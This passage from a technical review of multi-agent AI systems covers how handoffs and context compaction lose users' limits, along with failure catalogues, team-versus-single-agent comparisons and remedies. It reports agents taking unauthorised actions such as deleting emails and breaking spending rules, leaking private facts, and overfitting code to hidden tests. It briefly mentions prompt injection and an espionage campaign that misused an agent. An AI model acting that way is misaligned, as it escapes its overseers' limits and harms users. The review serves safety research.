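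Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction could have this effect. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b a similar instruction and a large inbox. Once its context passed 100,000 tokens, the system compacted it, and the agent received a message to carry on that did not authorise any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it deleted at least one afterwards in 30 of them.

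The instruction survived in only 25 of the 100 summaries. Agents deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where it was missing and in 2 of the 25 where it remained. Repeating the instruction immediately after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The drop supports Yue's explanation, but agents can still break a limit that is back in their context, as they did in those 13 sessions.

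### How well limits survive compaction

The same researchers placed 15 limits in long conversations and agent traces, then compacted the texts with several models and methods. On average, 17% of the limits survived. GPT-5.4 mini did best, but its survival rate ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the kind of text. Many of the texts joined separate conversations, so a limit from an earlier one may have looked obsolete. But no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 limits that occurred naturally in programming tasks.

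Limits survived more often when the context was shorter, when they came near its end, and when they were emphasized. In one set of agent traces, gpt-oss-120b kept 24.4% of limits stated in their plainest form and 38.3% of those introduced with "This is an important constraint". A user who repeats and stresses a limit therefore makes it more likely to survive but can't guarantee that it will.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents still followed a rule after compaction. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, received a rule, worked on other things and then received a request that would break it. No model broke the rule while it was in context. After compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received it. The rate after compaction was 59% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5 and zero for GLM-5.1.

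Violations of company rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on emailing people outside the firm, rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models learn to refuse many harmful requests in training, and compaction doesn't erase training. But compaction can remove a rule that applies to one company, or to forty of its customers, because that rule exists only in the context.

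GLM-5.1's good result came from its summaries. It broke the rules in 53% of runs when Chen gave it summaries written by DeepSeek, while DeepSeek broke them in 13% when it worked from GLM's summaries. Each figure comes from only 15 runs. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which holds standing instructions that many programs leave out of compaction. But when the rule came from the user during the conversation, as Dana's did, compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points.

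In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of losing limits from the effect of compaction itself. They wrote summaries that preserved the task but either kept or omitted its limits, then gave them to five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash. Agents took an unauthorised action in none of the 100 runs whose summary kept the limits and in 87 of the 100 runs whose summary omitted them. The agents could have finished the task in an authorised way in every run. Urgency alone made little difference.

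The 87% shows how readily agents use a forbidden tool when nothing in their context forbids it. It doesn't measure how often real summaries lose the limits, because the researchers omitted them on purpose. Agents did no harm when the forbidden action was impossible to carry out, which follows from the design but has a practical use. If the cleaning worker's password could not delete those forty customers' orders, the gap in its brief would lead only to an error message.

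### Harmless pieces of a harmful whole

Workers can also cause harm when they have received every relevant limit, because the harm may exist only in the combination of their tasks. Suppose a manager asks one worker which afternoons an employee left early and another which clinics hold weekly sessions on those afternoons. Each answer is innocuous on its own, but together they may reveal a medical condition. Wang and colleagues, in *Facts Without Rules*, cite work by Patil and colleagues that measured this kind of leak.

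Neither worker could have recognised the problem from its own task. A more cautious worker would refuse more legitimate requests without reliably stopping the harmful ones, because pieces of authorised and unauthorised jobs can be identically worded. Only an agent or person who can see several of the pieces, or the purpose behind them, can judge the whole job.

People have exploited AI agents' limited view of what their work is for. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign. According to the report, the model carried out tasks without the full context of their malicious purpose.

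### When withholding context protects

Giving every worker the full context would reduce these risks, but each worker could then leak more information. If a web page contains hidden instructions that take over the worker reading it, those instructions can extract only what is in the worker's context or what its tools can reach. A worker that compares suppliers' prices doesn't need the retailer's customer records, and withholding them protects them even if the worker misbehaves.

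*AgentLeak* (2026) measured leaks of private information in 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 70B. Multi-agent systems leaked it in their final output in 27.2% of cases, and single agents in 43.2%. But when the researchers also counted the agents' shared memory and the messages they sent each other, the multi-agent figure rose to 68.9%.

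How much that higher figure matters depends on the system. When one agent sends a private fact to another run by the same company, the message doesn't make the fact public, but the fact can now leak from the second agent's context too, and it may also have reached a log or an outside provider. A check on the final answer wouldn't detect any of this. The models are from 2024, so the rates may differ for current ones.

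In *Facts Without Rules*, GPT-5 mini revealed private facts in 20 of 48 outputs when it had the original conversation with all its restrictions, but in 2 of 48 when it worked from a handoff with an explicit restriction. A handoff that states the restriction can therefore be safer than the full conversation. When each fact came with a correct list of the people who could receive it, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B revealed no private facts. When 30% of the lists were wrong, they revealed private facts in 11 and 15 of 48 outputs, respectively.

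Withholding information from a worker can protect the quality of its work as well as privacy. Suppose a coder has to write a program that prices parcels, and the reviewer's private tests check parcels of 1, 5 and 12 kilograms. Without the tests, the coder has to implement the whole price list. If it had them, it could keep changing the program until those three prices were right, or write the three answers into the code. The program would then pass the tests but might still give the wrong price for a parcel of 3 kilograms.

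This can happen even if the coder does not intend to cheat, because passing the tests is its clearest measure of success. In *PerspectiveGap*, the average model gave roles about 2.2 surplus fragments per scenario. Sun and colleagues warn that such leaks can enable reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the task. The coder still needs to know every requirement that the tests check. If only the tests specify how the program should treat oversized parcels, withholding them as a safeguard leaves the coder's brief incomplete.

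### Passing on authority and responsibility

Existing designs try to pass the user's limits along with the task. The simplest keeps them in a list separate from the summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and copied any limits into such a list, which preserved more than 90% of them. This list serves an agent continuing its own work. But a worker should receive only the authority its task requires, so someone also has to decide which limits apply to it.

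*MasDrift* compares two ways of handling this. The first checks every proposed action against the user's original request, whichever agent proposes it. This reduced unauthorised actions with all six model configurations and lowered task completion by 1.6 points overall. The second passes a set of permissions down the chain, and each agent can narrow it but not widen it, so if an orchestrator leaves out a permission by mistake, no agent further down can restore it. This method blocked up to 54.5% of the actions the tasks required and lowered task completion by as much as 36.3 points.

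Checking against the original request works well when that request contains every limit, as it does in these tasks. But Dana's condition came in a separate message that the manager didn't write, so a checker that compared the deletion only with the manager's request for a faster backup would find nothing wrong.

Other proposals use digital signatures, which let software detect whether anyone has altered a text. *Signed but Not Safe* lists several that sign payments or the permissions passed from one agent to another. These signatures establish what an agent may do, but not whether a decision meets the user's requirements. Chen and colleagues therefore had the orchestrator list each requirement word for word, with a condition that ordinary code could check. Software then signed the list and checked the final decision against it.

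In tests with Qwen3-8B where the researchers interfered with the agents' messages or inputs, signed lists of requirements reduced decisions that broke a requirement from 69.4% to 9.0%. The remaining violations disappeared when the researchers supplied a perfect list, so they came from the orchestrator misreading the request, which signing the list can't correct. Without interference, signed lists did worse than ordinary structured handoffs on gpt-oss-20b (11.1% violations against 2.8%) and Gemma 4 12B (16.7% against 8.3%), though the researchers didn't test whether chance could explain these differences.

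The experiment used artificial tasks in which every requirement concerned numerical settings. Code could also check that no deleted order belongs to one of forty named customers. It would have more trouble checking whether the work served the manager's purpose, which was a faster backup. An archive would have served that purpose better than any deletion.

Passing every limit to every worker can cause a different problem. In the scheme that *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes, each policy assigns a proposed action a probability p of being a violation, and the system combines them:

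1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If ten policies each assign 5%, the combined figure is 40%, which may be enough to block an action that no single policy would. According to the paper, organisations with many policies will need tools to manage these interactions, and such tools don't exist yet.

Some proposals would make responsibility traceable afterwards. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes linking every delegation to the one it came from, so that an investigator could trace any action back to the original grant of authority, even when workers run on separate systems. The method records which tools agents use and what they use them on, but not the text of their briefs. The retailer could use it to find the delegation that caused the orders to be deleted, but someone would still have to read the brief to discover that Dana's condition was missing.

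Vishnyakova holds that the company that owns an agent is accountable for what it does, because the company sets the agent's policies and access rights. Under this view, the forty customers would know to complain to the company. But this does not settle whether the manager, Dana or the people who built the orchestrator should have made sure the condition reached the worker.

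## How often divided systems fail and how they compare with single agents

Researchers who deliberately remove a limit or a field name from a brief learn what harm the omission can do, but not how often such omissions harm ordinary runs. To measure this, other researchers have collected traces of whole systems and classified what went wrong. Others have compared divided systems with single agents on the same tasks.

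### The MAST catalogue

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, an influential catalogue of failures. The study covered seven frameworks, or software packages for running teams of agents. ChatDev, for example, imitates a software company whose agents design, write and test a program. Six of the frameworks, running on GPT-4o and Claude 3, failed on between 41% and 87% of their tasks. These figures can't be used to rank the frameworks, because most of them faced different tasks, and they include no single-agent baseline.

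Without a list of expected failures, the researchers read more than 150 traces from five frameworks and grouped the problems they noticed. Three people then independently labelled five traces using the draft categories. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. After they rewrote the definitions, agreement on two new sets of five traces was 0.92 and 0.84.

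OpenAI's o1 model labelled the remaining traces. When checked on the last set of five human-labelled traces, o1 found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and 83% of the labels it assigned matched theirs. Both figures are rough because the check used only five traces.

The final list has 14 failure modes in three groups. The April 2025 edition of the paper covers just over 200 traces, and the collection later grew to 1,642. That edition contains two different sets of shares, an older one in a diagram of the method and a newer one given as the main result. Each figure is a share of all the failures found, and one run can contain several failures.

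| Group | Failure | Older count (%) | Newer count (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Disobeying the task's requirements | 15.2 | 11.0 |
| | Disobeying the assigned role | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| | Repeating a step | 11.5 | 17.1 |
| | Losing conversation history | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| | Not recognising that the task is complete | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| Coordination | Restarting the conversation unexpectedly | 5.5 | 2.3 |
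| | Acting on a wrong assumption instead of asking | 2.1 | 11.7 |
| | Drifting away from the task | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| | Withholding crucial information | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 4.7 | 0.2 |
| | Acting against its own reasoning | 7.6 | 14.0 |
| Verification | Stopping too early | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| | Checking incompletely or not at all | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| | Checking incorrectly | 13.6 | 6.7 |

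Lost history, withheld information and failure to ask are the failure modes most closely tied to missing context. Together they make up 10.5% of failures in the older count and 16.6% in the newer one. The individual modes changed much more than the total, with failure to ask rising more than fivefold and withheld information falling by almost three quarters. Because the counts differ so much, the catalogue is better evidence that these failures occur than of how common each one is.

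### Why missing context gets few labels

One of the MAST examples shows how a single gap can produce several kinds of failure. A supervisor asked a phone agent to log in to an app with an email address and a password. The phone agent opened the app's documentation, which defined the username as the account's phone number. It tried the email address anyway, and the login failed. The phone agent then told the supervisor only that the credentials were wrong and asked for the right ones. The supervisor didn't ask what kind of username the app needed, and the agents kept trying to log in until the task failed.

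Cemri and colleagues use this run as an example of withheld information. But the supervisor also failed to ask, and someone who noticed only the repeated logins could label the failure a repeated step. The researchers acknowledge that missing information can result from an agent withholding it or ignoring another agent, from a long context, or from poor management of the history. They also found correlations of up to 0.63 between failure modes with similar symptoms, and they warn that an automatic labeller may misidentify the causes.

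Some losses of context wouldn't appear in the catalogue. Cemri and colleagues counted a run as a failure when it didn't achieve the task's objectives, so a labeller who hadn't seen Dana's message would probably count deleting the retailer's old orders as a success.

In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) examine causes more closely, using newer models such as Gemini 3 Flash. Their agents searched logs and measurements to find which service had caused a computer outage. The researchers used MAST to classify visible problems in these runs, such as abandoned plans and repeated tool calls. They separately checked whether the evidence for the right diagnosis had ever entered the agent's context. The agents often failed to fetch that evidence, but they seldom ignored evidence they had.

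These were single agents, so no handoff had removed the evidence. Causation also runs in both directions, since repeated calls fill context that the agent could have used for exploring. Even so, the result shows why counting visible behaviour can understate missing context, because repeated tool calls are easy to see in a trace but logs the agent never opened don't appear there.

The design of a system can cause failures too. When Cemri and colleagues rewrote the role descriptions in ChatDev, its success rate rose by 9.4 percentage points with the same model and the same user request. In a separate test, adding a check against the task's overall objectives raised the success rate by 15.6 points. But clearer wording from the user didn't always help. ChatDev wrote a version of Wordle with a fixed word list, although the game needs a new word each day, and it did so again when the researchers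 explicitly ruled out a fixed list.

### Newer catalogues

ChatDev and several other systems in MAST date from 2023 and 2024, and their agents often worked in a shared environment. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) catalogues failures among agents that keep private information and compares its list with MAST. Failing to ask and disobeying the task's requirements both become more serious when agents keep information private. The second corresponds to a mode called scope distortion. Other failures have no MAST equivalent, such as the team never discovering that one of its agents has a certain capability.

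Three MAST modes, including loss of conversation history, have no counterpart in the newer list because they require agents to share a process. But a worker with its own context can still lose history through compaction.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, from October 2026, covers discussions in which agents answer the same question over several rounds and read one another's answers. The researchers ran 7,300 tasks on open models, and 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. They built their catalogue of failures from the 3,211 that lasted more than one round. Agents failed to correct an error in 94.9% of these and made faulty group decisions, such as agreeing too early, in 83.4%.

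The first figure is high partly by definition, because a discussion that ends with a wrong answer hasn't corrected its errors. A comparison with 500 successful discussions is more informative. Of those, 91.2% also contained at least one error, and reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. But a persistent misreading of the question appeared in 60% of the failed discussions and only 8% of the successful ones.

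Access to evidence made the largest difference. When agents could retrieve documents, the failure rate on two sets of questions that require combining facts fell from 74.6% to 36.4%. Giving agents the missing facts prevented many failures that would otherwise have counted as bad group decisions. Going from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures. Because every agent could read the others' answers, these results provide little evidence about workers that receive only a brief.

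### A comparison across 260 configurations

None of these catalogues can establish whether a single agent would have done better. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using three families of models. They kept the instructions, tools and computing budget constant across 260 configurations. Their preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), describes the four teams:

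- Independent agents work in parallel without communicating, and a final step combines their outputs.
- Decentralised agents debate one another over several rounds.
- Centralised workers report to an orchestrator, which directs each round.
- Hybrid teams have an orchestrator, but the workers can also exchange messages directly.

The structures differ greatly in how many model calls they need. Suppose each agent takes ten steps in a round. By the preprint's formulas, which give growth rates without constant factors, three independent agents make about 30 calls, plus one to combine the results. In a centralised system, three workers make about 60 calls over two rounds, and the orchestrator makes two more. A single agent with the same 62 calls could take 62 steps in a row, seeing each result before choosing the next step.

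How teams compare with single agents depends on the task. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) reported, from an earlier stage of the research with 180 configurations, that teams did far better than single agents on tasks with parts that can run in parallel, and worse on sequential tasks. Anchan and Sen put the losses on sequential planning at up to 70%. Each step in such planning changes the conditions for the next, so extra workers can't start early and every handoff has to pass on the current state of the plan. Coordination also uses up steps that a single agent could have spent on the task.

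The structure of a team also determines where a mistake can spread. Independent agents can neither mislead nor correct one another, so a mistake reaches the final step unchallenged. An orchestrator can catch a mistake in one worker's report or copy it into every worker's next brief. In a debate, agents that started with the right answer can adopt another agent's wrong one. Kim and colleagues found that how much teams amplify errors depends on how well a single agent does on the task. This effect held in a stricter statistical test that allowed for related configurations (p = 0.030).

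The single agent's own score best predicted whether a team would help. For tasks with tools, adding agents was unlikely to improve the result once the single agent's accuracy exceeded about 45%, according to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*. This threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help or hurt in 94% of the configurations that Kim and colleagues used to validate it, on two benchmarks of programming and command-line work.

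If a single agent gets 90% of a benchmark right, a team can add at most 10 points but can lose many more through poor coordination. Luck may account for part of the similar pattern in *TeamBench*, but it probably explains less here, because averages over a whole benchmark vary less than scores on single tasks. If the threshold holds, a team will be worth trying on fewer tasks as models become more capable.

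Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts performance from measurements of how the agents coordinate. On data not used for fitting, it explained about 37% of the variation in performance (R² = 0.373). A better measure of each model's ability raised this to about 41% (R² = 0.413), which still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

The same formula correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of held-out configurations. This is consistent with the low R², because identifying the best structure requires only ranking the structures correctly, even if their predicted scores are inaccurate. If one structure is often the best, always choosing it would also give a fairly high success rate. Kim and colleagues present the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a structure, not a universal law.

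### More agents, more samples or more thinking

A team of five agents makes at least five model calls where a single agent may make one, and extra calls can improve the answer even if the agents never communicate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi distinguishes three ways to use the extra calls. A system can generate several independent answers and take the most common one (self-consistency), or it can let one agent think for longer. It can also let agents read one another's outputs, which is the only one of the three that tests whether coordination helps.

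Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed data from Choi and colleagues covering 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a simple vote over five agents' first answers, before any discussion, 74.7%, and a debate among the five agents 71.5%. The debate's 4.5-point advantage over a single answer therefore came from sampling, which raised accuracy by nearly 8 points. The debate then lowered it by about 3, despite using more computation.

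The fair comparison is stricter still, because agents in a debate also have to read one another's messages. Suppose K agents answer over T rounds and each reads the others' messages from the previous round. If r is the answer's share of the tokens in one ordinary sample (prompt plus answer), the debate uses as many tokens as this number of samples:

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

With five agents, two rounds and r = ½, this comes to 10 + 20 × ½ = 20. A debate of this size should therefore have to beat a vote over 20 samples before anyone attributes its gains to communication.

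Under the rule in *PACE* (Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation), a gain can be credited to coordination only if the divided system beats a single agent that used at least as many resources. A gain can be ruled out if a single agent did as well with the same resources or fewer. In Choi's data, the vote used only the first part of the debate's computation, so it rules out a benefit from those debates.

An audit of nine published studies found the same pattern on a larger scale. Multi-agent systems beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of these advantages disappeared or reversed when the baseline was a vote over several answers. Against sampled or budget-matched baselines, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average. The average difference was negative in all eight studies with such baselines and positive in the ninth, which was in a separate category.

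Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a simple reason why debate can hurt strong models more than weak ones. In each round, some wrong agents switch to the right answer with probability a, and some right agents switch to a wrong one with probability b. If these probabilities stay constant, a round of debate lowers average accuracy whenever it starts above:

a / (a + b)

Suppose debate corrects 30% of wrong answers (a) and spoils 10% of right ones (b), which puts the threshold at 75%. A group that starts at 50% accuracy gains 15 points and loses 5, so it rises to 60%. A group that starts at 85% gains 4.5 points and loses 8.5, so it falls to 81%. The stronger group gets worse because it has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil. This could contribute to the threshold that Kim and colleagues observed, although their teams did more than debate.

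Many of the audited systems gave every agent the same question and material. Messages between such agents can't add information, as the data processing inequality implies. Agents can gain from pooling evidence only if they start with different evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested agents with divided facts, using hidden-profile questions and an open model. Debate between these agents did better than a vote with a smaller budget, but worse than a placebo debate with mismatched content and worse than random guessing among the four options. The last two comparisons show that the agents hadn't used their evidence well, though the first alone would suggest that communication helped.

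### Where splitting clearly wins

According to Anchan and Sen, the audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues found that on almost every task, self-consistency beat six frameworks that design their own division of labour, often at less than a tenth of the cost. In practice, many of the frameworks behaved like self-consistency with additional steps. But the expert-designed system, with separate agents for each investor, raised GPT-5's score on the investor calculations from 57.0 to 96.5.

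The division changed what each agent had to read, and more samples are unlikely to explain a gain of that size because the baseline that scored 57.0 already took a vote over several answers.

In the most extreme example, a system built by Meyerson and colleagues solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of about a million moves without an error. The puzzle has disks on three pegs, and each move shifts one disk. For each move, the system collected votes until one option led the others by a set number. Meyerson and colleagues attribute the failure of single agents to growing context. With a fresh context for every move, their system's error rate per move stayed flat as the puzzle got longer.

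A small calculation shows how much work the voting does. Assume that each vote is right 99% of the time, that votes are independent and that there is only one wrong option. Without voting, a million moves would contain about 10,000 errors. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the chance of choosing the wrong move is:

1 / (1 + 99ᵏ)

With a lead of three votes, the chance of a wrong move is about one in 970,000, and the chance of a million perfect moves is 36%. With a lead of four, the chance of a wrong move falls to about one in 96 million, and the chance of a million perfect moves rises to 99%. The larger lead requires roughly one extra call per move.

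In *PACE*'s terms, the gain from voting comes from more samples, so the result doesn't measure the value of division alone. But voting works only while most votes are right. If a long context pushed the accuracy of a move below 50%, requiring a larger lead would make the wrong option more likely to win. Fresh contexts kept the error rate low enough for voting to remove almost all the remaining errors.

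Jha and colleagues also got a large gain from small contexts when diagnosing outages. Ordinary software follows a map of which services depend on which, and calls the model on one service at a time. Each call receives the evidence about that service and the conclusions about its neighbours. Suppose a database runs out of memory and looks like the source of an outage. If a later call finds that a surge of customers overloaded a service further up the map, the software sends that conclusion back, and the model reconsiders the database. This design averaged seven times the score of ordinary agents on a measure that requires the right diagnosis in most repeated runs. However, the researchers were testing their own method, and the ordinary agents scored poorly on that measure.

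In all three tasks, someone knew before the work began how to divide it, whether by investor, by move or by service. Each call needed only a few facts that were easy to name, so the message could include all or nearly all of them. A single agent would have had to read much more than any one call did. Ordinary software could handle much of the coordination because it could store the position of the disks or the map of services without summarising it.

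Having independent parts doesn't guarantee that a task will benefit from being divided. The facts in *Lost in Delegation* were independent, but there were too few to overload a single agent, so dividing them offered little benefit and some risk. Anthropic's 90.2% improvement came from searches that were both independent and long, and that also had a larger token budget. The worker also has to be able to do its part. GPT-4o gained only half a point from the same division that brought GPT-5 close to a perfect score.

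The automated frameworks gained little on the investor task, although they had the same numbers as the expert-designed system. This result matters most for an orchestrator that has to work out on its own how best to divide the task.

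## Ways to restore the missing context

In the divided systems that clearly beat single agents, the designers knew in advance which facts each call would need. An orchestrator dividing an open-ended job lacks that advance knowledge. Most remedies developers have tried change what a handoff message contains or let agents look up what it omits. A few train the models to communicate better.

### How much history to pass on

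*AOrchestra* compared the three policies for what a worker receives by changing only the context sent with each task and keeping the workers' model, tools and standing instructions the same. On 50 GAIA questions, the reported scores were 86% with only the brief, 84% with the orchestrator's full history and 96% with a selected part of it.

These averages don't match the paper's own breakdown by difficulty, where the percentages imply 19 easy, 27 medium and 4 hard questions. Adding up the correct answers gives 42 out of 50 (84%) for the brief, 42 (84%) for the full history and 46 (92%) for the selection. Even if selection got every question right that the other policies did, a four-question gap would arise by chance about one time in eight. The paper also doesn't name the model used in this comparison. Selection may well be the best policy for a worker with a narrow task, but this test is too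 small to establish it.

Larger tests exist for takeovers, in which one agent stops partway and another continues the rest of the job. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted Qwen3.6-27B while it worked on 75 real software issues. They picked 181 stopping points, such as the first edit or the first test result, and had three models continue from each. The successor always received the original request and the files as the first agent left them. In some runs it also received the first agent's full trace, a prose summary of it, or notes with fixed fields. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended with the issue solved and the number of input tokens the successor used.

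| What the successor received | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 4 31B | Devstral Small 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4%, 1.63 million | 42.5%, 738,000 | 34.3%, 3.94 million |
| Files and full trace | 52.5%, 811,000 | 49.2%, 300,000 | 49.2%, 1.66 million |
| Files and prose summary | 51.4%, 602,000 | 44.2%, 319,000 | 43.6%, 2.30 million |
| Files and structured notes | 50.8%, 660,000 | 43.6%, 317,000 | 44.8%, 2.30 million |

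The full trace increased the median length of the first prompt from 7,200 characters with the files alone to 87,000. It still cut total input by at least half, because successors given only the files spent many steps working out what the first agent had changed and tested. Notes of either kind saved about as much, with a first prompt of only 10,000 characters.

The effect on success was smaller. The trace helped all three models, but the gains from notes could be due to chance for Qwen and Gemma. In 61 of the 181 cases, the first agent had already solved the issue, so the successor only had to avoid breaking the fix. In the 110 cases with unfinished work, successors given only the files solved 13.6% to 23.6%, and the best form of handoff raised this to between 23.6% and 28.2%.

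History mattered most when the first agent had seen a test fail and edited the code in response. A successor can't tell from the files alone what failed or why the code changed. In these cases, passing on some record of the earlier work raised success by up to 12.9 points for Qwen and 19.4 for Devstral. The retailer's failed delete command is similar, since the database keeps no record of it.

Full history also did best in a second takeover test. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) had six models continue 739 invented tasks. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, met every requirement in 52.1% of tasks with the full history and 41.1% with only the most recent part of it. An agent that takes over a whole job can use most of what came before, but a worker given one piece of the job may not be able to. That could explain why full history helped here but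 not in *AOrchestra*.

### Briefs with required fields

The four fields in Anthropic's briefs (objective, output format, guidance on tools and sources, and boundaries) address different losses. For example, the objective conveys the purpose, and the output format makes reports easier to combine. Anthropic also told its orchestrator how much effort to assign, such as 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact and 10 to 15 per worker for a comparison. It did not publish measurements of what any of these fields achieved.

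Software can detect an empty required field and prompt the orchestrator to fill it in, which is an advantage over general advice to be thorough. A field for limits might have led the retailer's orchestrator to look for Dana's message.

Li and colleagues tested whether the form of a handoff matters when its length is fixed. GPT-4.1 turned each history into a prose summary or structured notes listing facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. A third version kept only the end of the transcript, word for word. The researchers scored how well GPT-5.4 continued from these handoffs. In one kind of task, an earlier agent had already updated a delivery address, and GPT-5.4 had to report the update without repeating it.

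| What GPT-5.4 received | Requirements met on average (%) | Tasks with every requirement met (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prose summary | 87.3 | 42.8 |
| End of the transcript | 89.7 | 44.7 |
| Structured notes | 92.8 | 52.1 |
| Full history | 94.5 | 57.9 |
| Correct current state, supplied by the researchers | 98.3 | 85.3 |

In the last row, the model receives much of the answer, so this row is a reference point rather than a remedy. The gap between it and the full history shows that GPT-5.4 often failed to work out the current state even when it had the necessary record.

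Two factors besides form partly explain why structured notes did better than prose. Some summaries had to be cut to fit the length limit, and on some tasks only the writer of the structured notes had the names of the required output fields. On the 429 tasks without either problem, structured notes still scored 3 points higher on average.

The advantage of structured notes over the end of the transcript is less certain. All six models met every requirement more often with structured notes. But when the researchers added one more requirement, that a particular field show the right order status, five of the six did worse with structured notes, by 4 to 10 points. Four of those five differences could be due to chance. The researchers also used GPT-5.4 to select tasks that depended on history, so the benefit of good notes is probably larger in this study than in ordinary work.

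In KC and Budathoki's test, structured notes were not clearly better than free-form summaries. The agents that received the notes could inspect the files and rerun tests, which may have made up for gaps in either kind of note. Structured notes therefore seem most worthwhile when the recipient has no other way to check the facts.

A model can also ignore a field it has received. Li and colleagues examined 19 tasks in which the notes recorded that the address update was complete. Models repeated the update in 2 of 114 runs, both on the same task. The error was rare, but repeating a completed payment would matter more than repeating an address change.

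### Making the limits field work

Putting restrictions under a "limits" heading does little by itself. Wang and colleagues, who studied how summaries lose privacy restrictions, moved the same restrictions from a section labelled as context to one labelled as instructions. With the two models they tested, this had no consistent effect on how many restrictions the summaries kept. Even when agents were told to preserve restrictions, private facts still appeared in 58 of 288 outputs from GPT-5 mini and 42 of 288 from DeepSeek-R1-32B.

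Attaching a list of permitted recipients to each fact was much more effective, although Qwen3-32B still revealed private facts in 4 of 48 outputs even with correct lists. Protection declined gradually as errors entered the lists. GPT-5 mini revealed private facts in 2 of 48 outputs when 5% of the lists were wrong, in 9 when 20% were wrong, and in 44 when every list was reversed. Software can enforce these lists exactly, so if a list wrongly includes a recipient, the software will allow disclosure to that recipient.

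The researchers filled in the correct lists themselves. In a real system, a model would have to extract them from a conversation, and Wang and colleagues consider reliable extraction an unsolved problem.

The text around a limit matters too. Sun and colleagues built several kinds of damaging handoffs in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. One kind put a plan or deadline before the unmet condition, so that stopping looked like a change to work in progress. Another mentioned an earlier approval of a similar case, which the next agent could mistake for approval of this one. A third turned a named person's duty into an optional check. A brief can guard against these by stating the limit as an instruction before the plan and naming the person who can lift it.

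### Copying and pointing instead of retelling

Each time a model rewords a fact, it may change or drop it. Details such as field names, file locations and the interface between two pieces of code need to be passed on exactly. The contract-checking agents in *AppSci-Bench* failed because a brief described a field instead of naming it. A system can avoid this by having ordinary software copy such details into the brief. In KC and Budathoki's structured notes, for example, software filled in the changed files and the latest test command from the logs, and the model wrote only the parts that required judgment.

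Software can also check that a worker's answer includes the exact details required. In Ehrlich and Blackman's *LCM* (Lossless Context Management), the orchestrator specifies the fields and data types of each answer. If a response doesn't match, the software sends back a description of the error and asks again, up to a set number of attempts. This check can detect that a year is missing, but not whether the year given is correct.

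For longer material, agents can pass a file's location and let the recipient open the original. *MarkovSim* (2026), a system that sets up and runs computer simulations for engineers, allows handoffs only through files with a fixed layout. The first agent writes a problem specification that refers to figures and data files by their paths. A planning agent turns the specification into a folder of step-by-step plans, and an engineer approves both before the next agent starts.

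The agent that runs the simulation receives only the plan. If the planning agent omits a condition from the specification, no later agent will see it unless the engineer notices the omission. In describing this design, the paper does not report how much context loss it prevents.

Li and colleagues' benchmark offers some evidence that file paths, which take few tokens, are worth including in a handoff. In 300 further tasks, models had to identify the code relevant to a software issue after another agent had begun investigating. When the first agent had already come across relevant files, structured notes kept 93.0% of their paths, compared with 12.6% for the end of the transcript. All six models located relevant lines of code more accurately with the notes, although the best scored only 0.26 out of a possible 1.

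Opening a file takes a step and uses some of the recipient's context, and the recipient may have a reason to open it only if the brief mentions what the file contains. Shared files can also change after an agent has read them, which leaves parallel workers acting on stale copies.

Written instructions can pass what one agent learns to many later ones. Anthropic built an agent that tried a flawed tool dozens of times, then rewrote the tool's description to help other agents avoid the same mistakes. Later agents with the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. This method uses tokens once and saves them on every later use, but it works better for lasting facts than for a temporary condition like Dana's.

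### Originals that agents can reopen

Ehrlich and Blackman's system addresses the permanent loss of information during compaction. It stores every message and tool result word for word in a database, and the model works from recent messages and summaries of older ones. Software adds the identifiers of the original messages to each summary, so the link doesn't depend on the model to include it. Agents can search the originals for a word or phrase. Files above about 25,000 tokens stay on disk, and the context contains only their path and a short description.

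Only workers may open the original text behind a summary, because reading it could fill the main agent's context again. If the main agent needs the exact wording of an old decision, it must send a worker to read the original text and report back. This adds another handoff, but a handoff with a narrow question is less likely to lose the answer than a summary written before anyone knew which details would matter.

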